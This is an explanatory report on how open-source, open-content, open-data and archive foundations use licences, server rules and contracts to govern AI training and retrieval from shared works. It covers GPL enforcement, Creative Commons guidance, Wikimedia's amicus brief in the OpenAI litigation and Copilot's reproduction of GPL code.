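# How open-source, open-content, open-data and research-archive foundations have set rules for AI use of shared works

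## Shared works, the bodies that look after them, and the stages of machine use

Volunteers write Wikipedia, programmers give away the source code of operating systems, photographers upload pictures that anyone may copy, and researchers post papers before journals print them. Such a resource is called a commons, which means that many people may use it and a community or body maintains it under shared rules. The organisations that maintain a commons, most of them nonprofits, are its stewards. They host a collection or write its rules, often without owning the copyright in any of it.

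AI developers train their models on these works, adjusting the models' learned parameters by processing a large body of text, images or code. *Commons Captured* (2026), a draft paper on Wikipedia, puts the encyclopedia's share of the training data at 3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 4.5 percent for Meta's LLaMA, both now several generations old. Stewards have responded mostly through private ordering, meaning rules that private bodies make through licences, contracts and technical standards, without legislation. How far such a rule reaches depends on what the steward controls and what a machine is doing with the work.

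### Four families of steward

The free software movement came first. Its central body, the Free Software Foundation (FSF), publishes the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone run, study, change and pass on a program. Its main condition, called copyleft, is that anyone who distributes the program, or something made from it, must do so under the GPL too. The FSF also owns the copyright in many programs in its GNU project, because it asks their contributors to sign over their rights. But most GPL software, including the Linux kernel, belongs to other people, and for that software the FSF controls only the wording of the licence.

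The two best-known bodies in open content have nearly opposite powers. Creative Commons (CC) writes a small set of licences, first released in 2002, that authors can attach to works such as texts or photographs. Their conditions range from credit alone to bans on commercial use or adapted versions. CC does not own these works and hosts very few of them. Beyond writing the licences, it relies on persuasion. The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers of Wikipedia and its sister projects and owns the trademarks in their names and logos, but its terms of use describe it as "only" a hosting provider. The editors write the articles and most of the editorial policy.

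Open data covers maps, measurements and facts. The OpenStreetMap Foundation publishes a world map drawn by volunteers. The volunteers license their additions to the foundation, which releases the whole database on share-alike terms, the equivalent of copyleft for data. Contributors to Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, waive their rights, so people who reuse the data have no licence conditions to meet.

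Research archives are the fourth family. arXiv distributes scientific preprints, and Software Heritage collects publicly available source code. Authors keep their rights, and the works carry many licences. But the archive controls its servers, so it can decide how fast and how much outsiders may copy, and on what conditions.

### Hosting without owning

Generally, only the copyright owner can sue for infringement. Eben Moglen, a Columbia law professor and for years general counsel of the Free Software Foundation (FSF), gives this as the reason the foundation collects rights from contributors. In *Why the FSF Gets Copyright Assignments from Contributors*, he explains that under US law a mere distributor generally cannot enforce a licence, and that when a work has several authors, successful enforcement depends on all of them cooperating.

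Wikipedia's many authors keep their copyright, and the Wikimedia Foundation tells people who ask it for permission that it does not own most of the site's content. The blog post *Could Wikipedia sue Neri Oxman?* (2024) was written after the investor Bill Ackman defended verbatim copying from Wikipedia by his wife, the designer Neri Oxman. It says that individual editors could sue but that the foundation, on the usual view, could not. The post found form letters that volunteers send to infringers, but little sign that anyone had gone to court.

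A steward that does not own the works also has trouble changing their licence terms. Gerwitz (2012) gives the example of Linux, whose developers would have to contact every contributor to move to a newer version of the GPL. Wikimedia's terms bar Wikipedia's editors from revoking a licence they have granted, so an editor who objects to AI training can stop contributing but cannot withdraw earlier text. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, complain that contributors have no way to permit public-interest use while refusing corporate use.

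An organisation that writes a licence can sometimes change the terms of works it has never owned or hosted. In 2009 Wikipedia moved from the GNU Free Documentation License to a Creative Commons one without asking each editor. It could do this because the text's existing terms already accepted later versions of the GNU licence, and the FSF, which wrote that licence, had issued a new version that allowed the switch.

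A court case may loosen the other limit. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that enforces the GPL, bought a Vizio television in 2018, found GPL software in it and asked for the source code. The law firm Baker Botts points out that when the Conservancy sued in 2021, it did so as a consumer who had bought a product, not as the software's creator. The Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reported a tentative ruling in its favour in December 2025. The judge sent the case to trial in February 2026, and PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gave 10 August 2026 as the start date for the jury trial in California. If recipients of a work can enforce its licence, there will be many more possible enforcers, though a television buyer who never received the source code is in a clearer position than a reader of Wikipedia.

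### One article, five stages

The editors of Wikipedia's article on honey bees, for example, have licensed their text under CC BY-SA 4.0, which permits any reuse, including commercial reuse, if the reuser credits the authors and releases adapted versions on the same terms. A link to the article is enough credit, because each article has a history page that lists everyone who worked on it.

*Fetching.* A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically and in bulk, requests the page from Wikimedia's servers. A developer can also download a file of the entire encyclopedia, or pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, a feed with commercial-grade speed and support. The server's operator can set and enforce limits at this stage. Wikimedia's terms forbid placing an undue burden on its servers, and the Wikimedia Foundation's *Access policy* for one of its data interfaces says the foundation may block,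 without notice, any program that does not identify itself.

*Storing and filtering.* The developer strips out menus and formatting, removes duplicates, scores the text for quality and keeps what passes. Credit is easily lost at this stage, because without the article's address, a reader of the plain text file can't trace it back to the history page. Many developers get their Wikipedia text from a dataset somebody else assembled, rather than from Wikimedia's servers.

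*Training.* Software cuts the text into short fragments, and the model predicts each fragment from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct fragments slightly more probable. The honey bee article leaves behind tiny changes to the parameters, mixed in with those from every other document. The article's text can still be recoverable. *Commons Captured* cites research in which models reproduced Wikipedia text nearly word for word.

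When a trained model answers a question such as how bees find their way home without retrieving any documents, it generates the reply from its parameters, so there is usually no record of what each article contributed.

In *retrieval*, the system searches for relevant pages when a user asks a question, fetches the honey bee article or a stored copy of it, and places passages from it in the model's input. The operator knows exactly which page the system used, and showing a link is technically easy.

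Four kinds of instrument can apply at these stages. In the table below, a preference signal is a machine-readable statement of how a work may be used, and is not binding by itself.

| Stage | Licence | Preference signal | Server rule | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | Permits copying on conditions | Crawler can read it before downloading | Applies: limits, blocks, identification | Can set price, speed and permitted uses |
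| Storing and filtering | Covers stored copies and any dataset passed on | Can serve as a filter, if it stays attached to the work | Out of reach | Can require deletion or updates |
| Training | Matters only if training needs permission | Can state a wish about training | Out of reach | Can allow or forbid it |
| Answering from the model | Matters if the output reproduces protected text | Little left to attach it to | Out of reach | Can require credit |
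| Retrieval | Covers passages shown to the user | Can state a separate wish | Applies again to each new request | Can require credit and links |

Server rules work at the first and last stages, when a machine has to request the page. Only a contract reliably covers what happens in between. The licence column is uncertain because copyright exceptions, such as fair use in the United States and the European rules on text and data mining, permit some copying without the owner's permission, and copying under an exception does not have to meet the licence conditions.

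### How private rules came to be followed

Long before anyone trained a language model, even companies with no particular commitment to free software were complying with the GPL. Copyright lets only the owner distribute a work. The licence gives others permission on a condition, and a company that breaks the condition loses that permission. Moglen (2001) described how the licence was enforced: someone emailed a report, the FSF checked the facts, and a quiet first contact was usually enough. Larger or repeated violations led to compliance programmes whose managers reported to the foundation. In about ten years Moglen had enforced the licence dozens of times without going to court or insisting on damages. Much of the pressure to comply came from customers and employees, because companies did not want a reputation for stealing free software.

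Courts then confirmed a lawyer's confidence that the GPL was enforceable. In April 2004 the developers of netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic, won a preliminary injunction in a Munich court against the German subsidiary of Sitecom, a router maker. Höppner (2004), in *The GPL prevails*, calls it the first judgment anywhere on the GPL's validity. WilmerHale's *Second Injunction Enforcing GPL Issued in Germany* gives the reasoning that Sitecom either never had a right to distribute the code or had one under the GPL and lost it by breaking the terms. The company settled and posted the licence on its router's help page.

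The American counterpart, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, concerned a different open-source licence. A district court had thought the licence so broad that ignoring its terms could not amount to infringement. The appeals court disagreed in 2008. According to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*, the terms were conditions of the permission, not just contractual promises, so breaking them infringed copyright. Stanford CIS (2008) adds that the court considered non-financial interests worth protecting, including credit and the chance to attract collaborators to a project.

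None of this produced close to full compliance. According to *Scary Copyleft* (2020), Moglen came to argue publicly that enforcement could not bring widespread compliance, because violators far outnumber enforcers and each violation costs money to detect and pursue. When the Linux developer Patrick McHardy pursued companies aggressively, others in the community attacked his campaign as "copyright profiteering". The FSF's founder, Richard Stallman, restated the gentler approach in *RMS comment on GPL enforcement* (2017), which was to start with a private, civil conversation and aim for compliance. The successes also all involved distributed copies, a feature that does not carry over easily to AI. The GPL's copyleft condition takes effect when someone distributes a program, and anyone can buy a router containing a copy and take it apart.

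Creative Commons licences spread because they are convenient. Photographers can use a standard text without hiring a lawyer, and people who want to reuse their photographs do not have to negotiate terms. Sites such as Flickr built the choice of licence into the upload page.

The robots.txt convention had no legal force. In 1993 and 1994 early web crawlers, then known as robots, swamped some servers with rapid requests and crawled parts of sites that made no sense to copy. Martijn Koster, a webmaster with this problem, proposed that a site's operator place a text file at a fixed address, listing robots by name and the paths each should stay out of. An asterisk stands for all robots, and a single slash for the whole site. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) records a consensus of 30 June 1994 among most robot authors on a mailing list, and states that the standard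 "is not enforced by anybody". Yet Koster (1994), announcing the document three days later, reported that most robots in operation already used the method or had promised to.

The robots exclusion protocol worked because the people who ran the robots had helped write it, and following it took only one small extra download. Search engines, which adopted it next, also had reason to stay on good terms with the sites they indexed, and those sites wanted visitors. Since both sides gained, nobody had to settle whether the protocol was binding. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) noted that after 25 years it was still not an official standard. It became a proposed internet standard in 2022, but *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, only requests that crawlers honour the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

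The 1994 document also describes a drawback that has since become more important. Only the server's administrator can edit the file, so a Wikipedia editor or a photographer on Flickr has no control over its contents.

### The Flickr faces

In 2019, Flickr's photographers learned how little say they had in the use of their photos. That January, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to make facial recognition fairer to people whom earlier systems often misidentified. In *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*, Raicu quotes IBM's announcement that it had annotated a million facial images from a public Creative Commons collection. That collection was a list of 100 million Flickr photos that researchers at Flickr and Yahoo, its owner at the time, had published in 2014. IBM's dataset contained links to the photos and IBM's annotations.

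In March NBC News reported on the dataset and built a tool that let Flickr users look themselves up. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, found a self-portrait, a photo of a friend's family eating ice cream and about a dozen other shots, all of which she had put under a Creative Commons licence. She would have felt differently "if anybody had asked at all", she said in CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*. IBM told Fortune that it gave access only to verified researchers and that individuals could opt out. They had to email the company to do so, and NBC found that removal was almost impossible in practice because IBM had published no list of the photos, according to Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*.

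In *Copyright Law Should Not Restrict AI Systems From Using Public Data*, New (2019) defended IBM by arguing that the licence allowed use for any purpose. This is an overstatement, because some Creative Commons licences exclude commercial use, and IBM was careful to describe its project as research. But on the main point, New was close to Creative Commons' own position. In its statement of 13 March, *Use and Fair Use*, Creative Commons said that fair use may permit such copying whatever the licence, and that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" or to address research ethics, which it saw as matters for public policy.

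The reply disappointed people who had hoped for a defence of their photographs, but it is hard to fault legally. The photographer granted the licence, while the people in the picture had the strongest complaint. They usually own no copyright in it and, as Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) pointed out, had not consented. No copyright licence could have given consent on their behalf, however it was worded. An Illinois law that requires companies to get permission before collecting biometric data addressed their complaint much more closely.

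Nvidia, which had trained a face-generating system on 70,000 Flickr photos, put up its own lookup tool and suggested that users who objected tag their pictures "no_cv", for "no computer vision". The tag was a small-scale preference signal that worked only if later researchers chose to look for it.

Creative Commons returns to the episode in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) and still holds that copyright is not a governance framework. It is now more worried that, without such a framework, people who want to share but can attach few effective conditions may restrict access instead. The result would be enclosure, in which somebody restricts or sells the use of a shared resource.

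### Four questions for any instrument

Whether a given rule can do better than the licences on West's photographs depends on four things.

Contracts, copyright licences and preference signals differ in whom they bind. A contract binds the company that signed it, but not anyone who later gets the data from that company. A copyright licence stays with the work however many times it is passed on, but it constrains only those who do something that needs the owner's permission. A preference signal binds no one unless a law or a contract gives it force.

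The effect of a rule depends on the stage of machine use it covers. A rule about downloading does not restrict a developer who already has the file, and a rule about credit in published copies may not apply to training.

How easily outsiders can detect a breach depends on where the work is used. The Conservancy could inspect a television, and a server's operator can check its logs, provided crawlers identify themselves accurately. But a training set is usually kept inside a company, and West learned about IBM's only because journalists had built a search tool.

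The consequences of a detected breach vary. Sitecom faced an injunction. An abusive crawler may lose its access, and a customer who breaks a contract may lose the feed or owe damages. The robots.txt protocol itself sets no penalty for a crawler that ignores it, so any consequence has to come from the server's operator or a court.

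## Creative Commons licences and the law on training and retrieval

Anyone who copies a work under a copyright exception need not meet the conditions of its licence, and the Creative Commons licences provide for this. Whether an AI developer must credit Wikipedia's editors therefore depends first on several questions of copyright law.

### When a condition applies

A Creative Commons licence applies only if copyright protects the material. Copyright covers an author's way of expressing something, but not the facts or ideas expressed. Anyone may repeat that a honey bee dances to tell the hive where food is, but Wikipedia's editors own the copyright in the sentences they wrote to explain the dance.

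The act must also be one that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work, or showing it to the public. Reading a page is not reserved, but software can hardly process a page without copying it, so most machine uses meet this requirement.

Countries differ most in their exceptions to copyright. US courts apply fair use, a flexible test in the Copyright Act that weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Judges usually give most weight to the purpose and the market effect. A use with a new purpose or character, which courts call transformative, has a good chance of being ruled fair. The European Union has a fixed list of exceptions instead. Two of them, adopted in 2019, cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. Research organisations may mine anything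 they can lawfully access. Everyone else, including companies, may do the same unless the copyright owner has opted out, which for online works requires a machine-readable notice.

The licence's conditions matter only to a developer who still needs permission, and they take effect at different points. Version 4.0 of the licences requires credit when someone shares the work with the public, and share-alike when someone shares an adapted version. A company that copies a CC BY-SA article onto its own servers and shows it to nobody therefore has permission, and neither condition applies yet. For this reason, even a court that rejected fair use for training would not automatically find a developer in breach of Wikipedia's CC BY-SA licence. The NonCommercial condition is different because it limits the permission itself. A company that copies a NonCommercial photograph for profit has no licence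 to do so, even if the copy never leaves its servers.

A reuser who breaks a condition loses the licence automatically, but regains it by fixing the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

### Training on an encyclopedia article

A developer in California who downloads the honey bee article and trains a model on it has copied a copyrighted text, so the legal outcome depends on fair use.

The American trial courts that have ruled do not agree. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the federal court for the Northern District of California found training on authors' books "transformative—spectacularly so" and held that it was fair use. He ruled that Anthropic's library of pirated books was a separate use and was not fair, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that claim. This limit gives open collections little protection, because developers can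 copy works such as Wikipedia without piracy.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. But he suggested that other authors might win by showing that AI-written books were crowding theirs out of the market. This theory, now called market dilution, would greatly extend copyright. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, which replies that copyright law gives *Bridgerton*'s author no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market if readers buy them instead. The theory also matters to Wikipedia, which has no sales but stands to lose visits to AI.

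*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* had gone the other way in February 2025. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, used Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to train a competing legal search tool. Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the federal court in Delaware, held that this was not fair use. Hollich's presentation for Creative Commons, *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, gives the outcome as "Training is not fair use", which is broader than what Bibas decided. Ross's tool found judges' opinions and wrote no text of its own. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for writers who favour wide access, filed a brief supporting Ross in the appeal. According to the law professor Matthew Sag, the appeal was still before the Third Circuit in September 2026. EFF counts it among three early AI copyright appeals, with *Bartz* and *Doe v. GitHub*, a dispute over open-source code.

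On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice sided with AI developers on training, in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in *In re OpenAI*. That New York case combines suits by the New York Times, other publishers and book authors. The department asked the court to judge each use of a work separately, and addressed only training. It argued that a developer copies articles so that a model can learn statistical patterns in written text, which is a different purpose from informing or entertaining readers. It warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees. It also rejected the theory of market dilution. It noted that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and argued that under this theory she would have owed him money for her own books.

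According to a footnote in the statement, publishers can still sell developers access to real-time or paywalled material however courts decide the fair use question. This point is more useful to stewards than the statement's main argument. Wikimedia can also sell access, because its control over its servers does not depend on copyright.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, contrasts the Justice Department's position with a May 2025 report from the US Copyright Office. The Office thought that whether training was fair depended on facts such as where the training material came from, what the model produces and whether licences were available. Sag mostly agrees with the Justice Department but thinks it separates training from output too sharply. He imagines a developer who trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels and releases a system that reliably produces close imitations of them. He argues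 that it would be artificial to ignore those imitations when deciding whether the training was fair.

The statement does not bind the judge, Sidney Stein. The parties asked him in September to decide the fair use question without a trial, and the case was still pending on 20 November 2026, when Kang's article appeared. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag notes that Stein's ruling will be the first on training in the Second Circuit, the group of federal courts that covers New York.

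A developer in Europe would rely on the mining exceptions. In the German case *Kneschke v. LAION*, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that publishes a dataset of links to billions of captioned images on the web. While building the dataset, LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check that the caption fitted. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, and the city's higher regional court dismissed his appeal in December 2025. Companies can use a dataset that such a body has lawfully built, but they need their own exception for whatever they copy. *Like Company v. Google*, which a Hungarian court referred to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025, concerns a company's chatbot. According to Hollich, the outcome was that the mining rules allow training but outputs may infringe.

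Hollich also lists an outcome in OpenAI's favour in India, where the news agency ANI sued the company in the Delhi High Court in 2024. Under that outcome, training is fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. The British case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, does not settle whether training is lawful, because Getty dropped that part of its claim during the trial. It had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom.

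In most of these places, the developer would not need the licence to train on the honey bee article. If a court followed *Ross*, the developer could rely on CC BY-SA, which permits the copying and imposes conditions only when the developer shares the text with the public.

### When the text comes back out

Models are most likely to repeat passages that appeared many times in their training data, as passages from Wikipedia tend to. In November 2025, two European courts gave nearly opposite answers to the legal question of whether a model that can repeat a passage contains a copy of it.

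On 4 November the High Court in London held in the Getty case that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them. A week later the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court found that OpenAI had infringed both by storing the lyrics in the model and by reproducing them in its answers. It refused to apply the mining exception because keeping the lyrics went beyond analysing them.

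Unlike GEMA's songwriters, Wikipedia's editors have licensed their work to everyone, including OpenAI. On the Munich court's reasoning, a model that had memorised the honey bee article would contain a copy of it. CC BY-SA would allow that copy as long as the model stayed on the developer's servers. The developer would have to give credit if it published the model's parameters or showed the passage to a user, because either would share the copy. If the model had adapted the passage, share-alike would also require the developer to offer the adapted text on the same terms.

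American developers have a weaker legal position on outputs than on training. On 27 October 2025 Judge Stein refused to dismiss claims that ChatGPT's answers infringed the copyrights of novelists including George R.R. Martin. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, Sag reads the opinion as suggesting that short summaries of popular novels are very likely infringing unless they qualify as fair use. Wikipedia has thousands of such summaries. A strict rule on outputs would give its editors rights over chatbots' answers, but they might lose part of their own encyclopedia.

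### Giving credit for a retrieved page

The operator of a retrieval system knows which pages the system used. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), by Jack Hardinges of Creative Commons and Irina Bejan of the nonprofit OpenMined, describes how Anthropic's Claude uses this information to credit sources. The system splits the retrieved material into chunks and gives each an identifier. The model cites the identifiers of chunks that support its claims, and the user sees them as footnotes with links. An optional feature inserts quotations directly from the source. Pleias, a developer of small open models, has its models write the quotations themselves, which is more flexible, but the wording may not match the source exactly.

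Nobody has an equivalent for training. Hollich writes that it is generally impossible to trace individual works reliably to specific answers. A developer could publish a list of everything in its training data, including the honey bee article, but the list would not show whether the article influenced a given sentence about bees.

Operators often leave out credit even where it is easy to give. Hardinges and Bejan cite a study led by the AI Disclosures Project in which leading search-enabled models gave no attribution in more than 30 percent of their responses. The study dates from 2025, so current products may do better. But it counted any attribution, which is a looser standard than licence compliance. Creative Commons recommends giving the title, author, source and licence. Even with Wikipedia, where a link is enough to credit the authors, a reuser still has to name the licence, and chatbots'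 footnotes seldom do.

Whether a chatbot's operator legally owes this credit is unsettled. An answer that only reports facts about bees in its own words uses nothing that copyright protects, so no licence condition applies. A quoted paragraph does copy protected text, and a close paraphrase falls somewhere between the two. *Like Company* began with a dispute of this kind, after Google's chatbot summarised a Hungarian news site's article about a plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The case is an imperfect guide to Wikipedia because the publisher relied partly on a special right that EU law gives the press.

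| What happens to the article | United States | European Union | What CC BY-SA asks if no exception applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains on it | Fair in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, not in *Ross*; Judge Stein has yet to rule | Mining exceptions apply unless the owner has opted out | Nothing until the developer shares the text |
| A model repeats a memorised passage | Claims over outputs are going ahead in New York | Infringement, according to the Munich court | Credit, and share-alike for adapted text |
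| A chatbot shows a retrieved passage | Undecided | Possibly infringement | Credit, and share-alike for adapted text; the operator knows the source |

### Why Creative Commons left the licences alone

Creative Commons reviewed its advice to licensors and announced the result on 3 September 2026 in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*. The advice, which has not substantially changed, is to choose the most permissive licence that meets one's goals for a work and to mark it clearly. In Hollich's summary, more restrictive licences may make a work less usable, above all for people, "while doing little to prevent AI usage".

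A biology teacher might put a worksheet online under a NonCommercial licence in the hope of keeping it out of training sets. The licence will deter a small company that runs paid evening classes, but an AI developer who relies on fair use will not need its permission. A NoDerivatives licence would stop another teacher from publishing a translation, while the developer could still train on the worksheet.

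This advice is right where an exception covers training, but less certain elsewhere. If the Third Circuit upholds *Ross*, or more courts follow Munich in finding copies inside models, a commercial developer could rely on CC BY-SA for those copies but not on a NonCommercial licence, so a photographer could reasonably choose NonCommercial. To enforce the licence, though, the photographer would still have to find out that a picture was in a training set and then pay for a lawsuit, while the evening classes would lose the material immediately.

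A new "no AI training" condition would have faced the same problem, since a developer covered by a copyright exception needs no licence. Creative Commons acknowledges in its announcement that works now move through systems "far beyond the reach of copyright licensing". It could in principle have redrafted the licences as contracts that override exceptions, but the new wording would also bind the critics, teachers and researchers who depend on them.

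Leaving standard terms alone also has practical advantages. A Wikipedia editor can copy a paragraph from another CC BY-SA site without studying its conditions. Works under a variant with an AI clause could not be mixed with existing CC BY-SA works, because adapted share-alike text has to stay under compatible terms. The variant also would not withdraw permissions that people have already given.

Licensors also want different things. Some would refuse only facial recognition, and others only use by corporations, while many scientists are happy for any machine to process their papers. One clause could not express all these preferences. Creative Commons has moved these choices into a separate project, CC Signals, which includes a contract for bulk access.

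### The Wikimedia Foundation's middle position

On 29 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation asked Judge Stein for permission to file an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case) in support of neither side. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, describes the foundation's positions. The foundation argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers likely was not, so OpenAI should follow the licences on those pages. It also argues that copying a page from a website should not count as a "use" under copyright law.

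The foundation depends on both AI tools and publishers, which largely explains the brief. Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) reports that volunteers can use language models to identify vandalism, detect copyright violations and find articles that need improvement. A ruling against training could restrict such tools. But editors also need published sources to cite. In a post quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, the foundation warned that blanket fair use "could lead to a more closed web". If any chatbot can reproduce a newspaper's articles, the newspaper has a reason to put them behind a paywall, which would prevent editors without access from checking claims against them.

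According to Folha de S.Paulo, Wikimedia complains that ChatGPT and similar services reproduce Creative Commons text without necessarily meeting the credit and share-alike conditions, and that chatbots may reduce the number of people who visit Wikipedia. Wikipedia finds its new editors and most of its donors among its visitors.

The position on fetching is the least intuitive of the three. If a download is not itself a use, a court has to judge the copy by what the developer does with it afterwards. This would protect researchers, archivists and developers of Wikipedia's own maintenance tools, who all download pages in bulk for harmless purposes. It would also mean that nobody could bring a copyright claim over a crawler's copying alone, however disruptive the crawling was. Wikimedia loses little by taking this position, because it does not own the copyright in the articles and can still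 block the crawler.

Sag (2026) takes nearly the same view in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, arguing that taking training material from unsavoury sources bears on market harm and is not a distinct use. As Rijo points out, the news publishers want the opposite and are trying to hold OpenAI liable at the point of acquisition. *Bartz* partly supports them, because Judge Alsup assessed Anthropic's pirated library separately from the training.

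The more important disagreement for publishers, though, is over training. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs* (Albanese, 2026) quotes the Association of American Publishers and its allies, who argue that broad readings of fair use "displace the market mechanisms Congress established" where licensing is practical. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, adds that markets for training licences already exist and that training is not transformative. The market argument applies poorly to Wikipedia, whose editors give their text away and lose no fees.

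*Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026), a post on the copyright blog Copyhype, argues that a court weighing the public benefit of AI must also count what society loses when its sources of information weaken, and uses Wikipedia as the example. On this view, training alone can cause the damage, because a model that has learned the encyclopedia's contents can answer from its parameters and the reader never visits the site. Wikimedia's distinction between training and retrieval does not address that loss. The best defence of the distinction is that such an answer usually conveys facts, which copyright has never protected, so a remedy would have to come from outside copyright law.

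OpenAI maintains that its outputs do not infringe. It has said little publicly about Wikimedia's intermediate position. On 30 October it published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, notes that Wikimedia's was not among them. OpenAI's strongest precedent on retrieval is probably *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), where the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan books and show short snippets in search results. A chatbot that quotes two sentences from an article and links to it seems to be doing much the same thing.

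But the court approved the snippets partly because they were too fragmentary to replace a book. In 2018 it ruled against TVEyes, a service that let subscribers search television broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. An answer built from long passages of Wikipedia, which saves the user from visiting the site, is closer to those clips than to the snippets. AI companies' supporters also argue that nobody could negotiate licences for the billions of works used in training, a point Sag stresses. This argument is much weaker for retrieval, where the system has fetched a particular page and the licence is free.

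Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs on 6 November, and *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Wikimedia's among them. Kang counts 29 supporting the plaintiffs, 19 supporting the defendants and eight supporting neither. Approval allows the judge to consider a brief but doesn't mean he agrees with it. If he adopted the foundation's distinction, OpenAI would have to credit Wikipedia whenever ChatGPT reproduced protected text from a retrieved article, but the right to sue over a missing credit would still belong to the editors who wrote the text.

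## Copyleft software licences and code-writing models

A company can satisfy many Creative Commons licences by crediting the author, but the GPL requires more. Anyone who distributes a compiled program containing GPL code must offer the source code, keep the copyright notices and include the licence text, and copyleft extends to the whole combined program. These duties begin only with distribution, so a variant, the Affero GPL (AGPL), also covers online services. Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network must offer them the source code.

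These rules became an issue for AI in June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub is a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, and OpenAI had trained Copilot's underlying model, Codex, on public code from the site. *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* (Kühn, 2022) reports that GitHub admitted the GPL's text had appeared more than 700,000 times during training. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that training on public data was fair use and that "the output belongs to the operator".

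A programmer who disagrees could argue that the model derives from GPL code, that its output copies such code, or that someone unlawfully removed the copyright notices.

### Whether the model derives from the code

*GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, a post on the programmer Drew DeVault's blog, makes the broadest claim. It argues that a model is a derivative work of its inputs because it results from applying an algorithm to them, and that it therefore passes their licence obligations on to the programs it helps create. Kühn, a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, is more cautious and says the model is "probably" a work based on GPL code.

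The blog post's reasoning is too broad. A table of word frequencies in a novel also results from applying an algorithm to it, but the novelist has no claim to the table. In US law, a derivative work must contain some of the original's protected expression. Whether a model does depends on whether its parameters can hold a copy, on which the London and Munich courts disagreed. Even on the Munich court's view, only passages that the model can repeat would count as copies.

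Another obstacle is that the GPL requires the release of source code only when someone distributes the software. Copilot's model stays on its operator's servers and customers receive only suggestions, so the duty does not arise. The argument for applying copyleft is stronger for models whose parameters anyone can download, and perhaps for online services whose models were trained on AGPL code.

If a court ruled that a downloadable model was derived from GPL code and rejected a fair use defence, the developer might be unable to comply with the licence. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) suggests that the model, its training code and any new data would arguably all need a compatible copyleft licence. No such licence exists for a model trained on most of GitHub, because some programs are licensed only under version 2 of the GPL and others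 only under version 3, and the two versions do not allow a combined work. The realistic remedies would be damages or an order to stop distributing the model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) still described how such licences apply to models as unsettled.

### A short function from Quake III

A claim over a model's output is more conventional, because a court can compare two pieces of code. The best-known example comes from Quake III Arena, a game whose source code id Software released under the GPL in 2005. Its function Q_rsqrt, about a dozen lines long, quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number, a calculation that 3D games perform constantly.

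The function reads the bits that store the number *x* as an integer, halves it and subtracts the result from a fixed constant. Reading the new bits as an ordinary number again gives a rough estimate, *y*. The function then replaces *y* with *y*(1.5 − 0.5*xy*²), which is much closer. For *x* = 4, the rough estimate is about 0.483 and the improved one is 0.499, while the true value is 0.5.

Soon after Copilot's release, a user showed it reproducing this function, including the original comments. Kühn adds that Copilot then suggested a licence without copyleft. Many programmers had pasted the function into their own projects, often without the GPL notice, which probably explains why Copilot memorised it and suggested the wrong licence.

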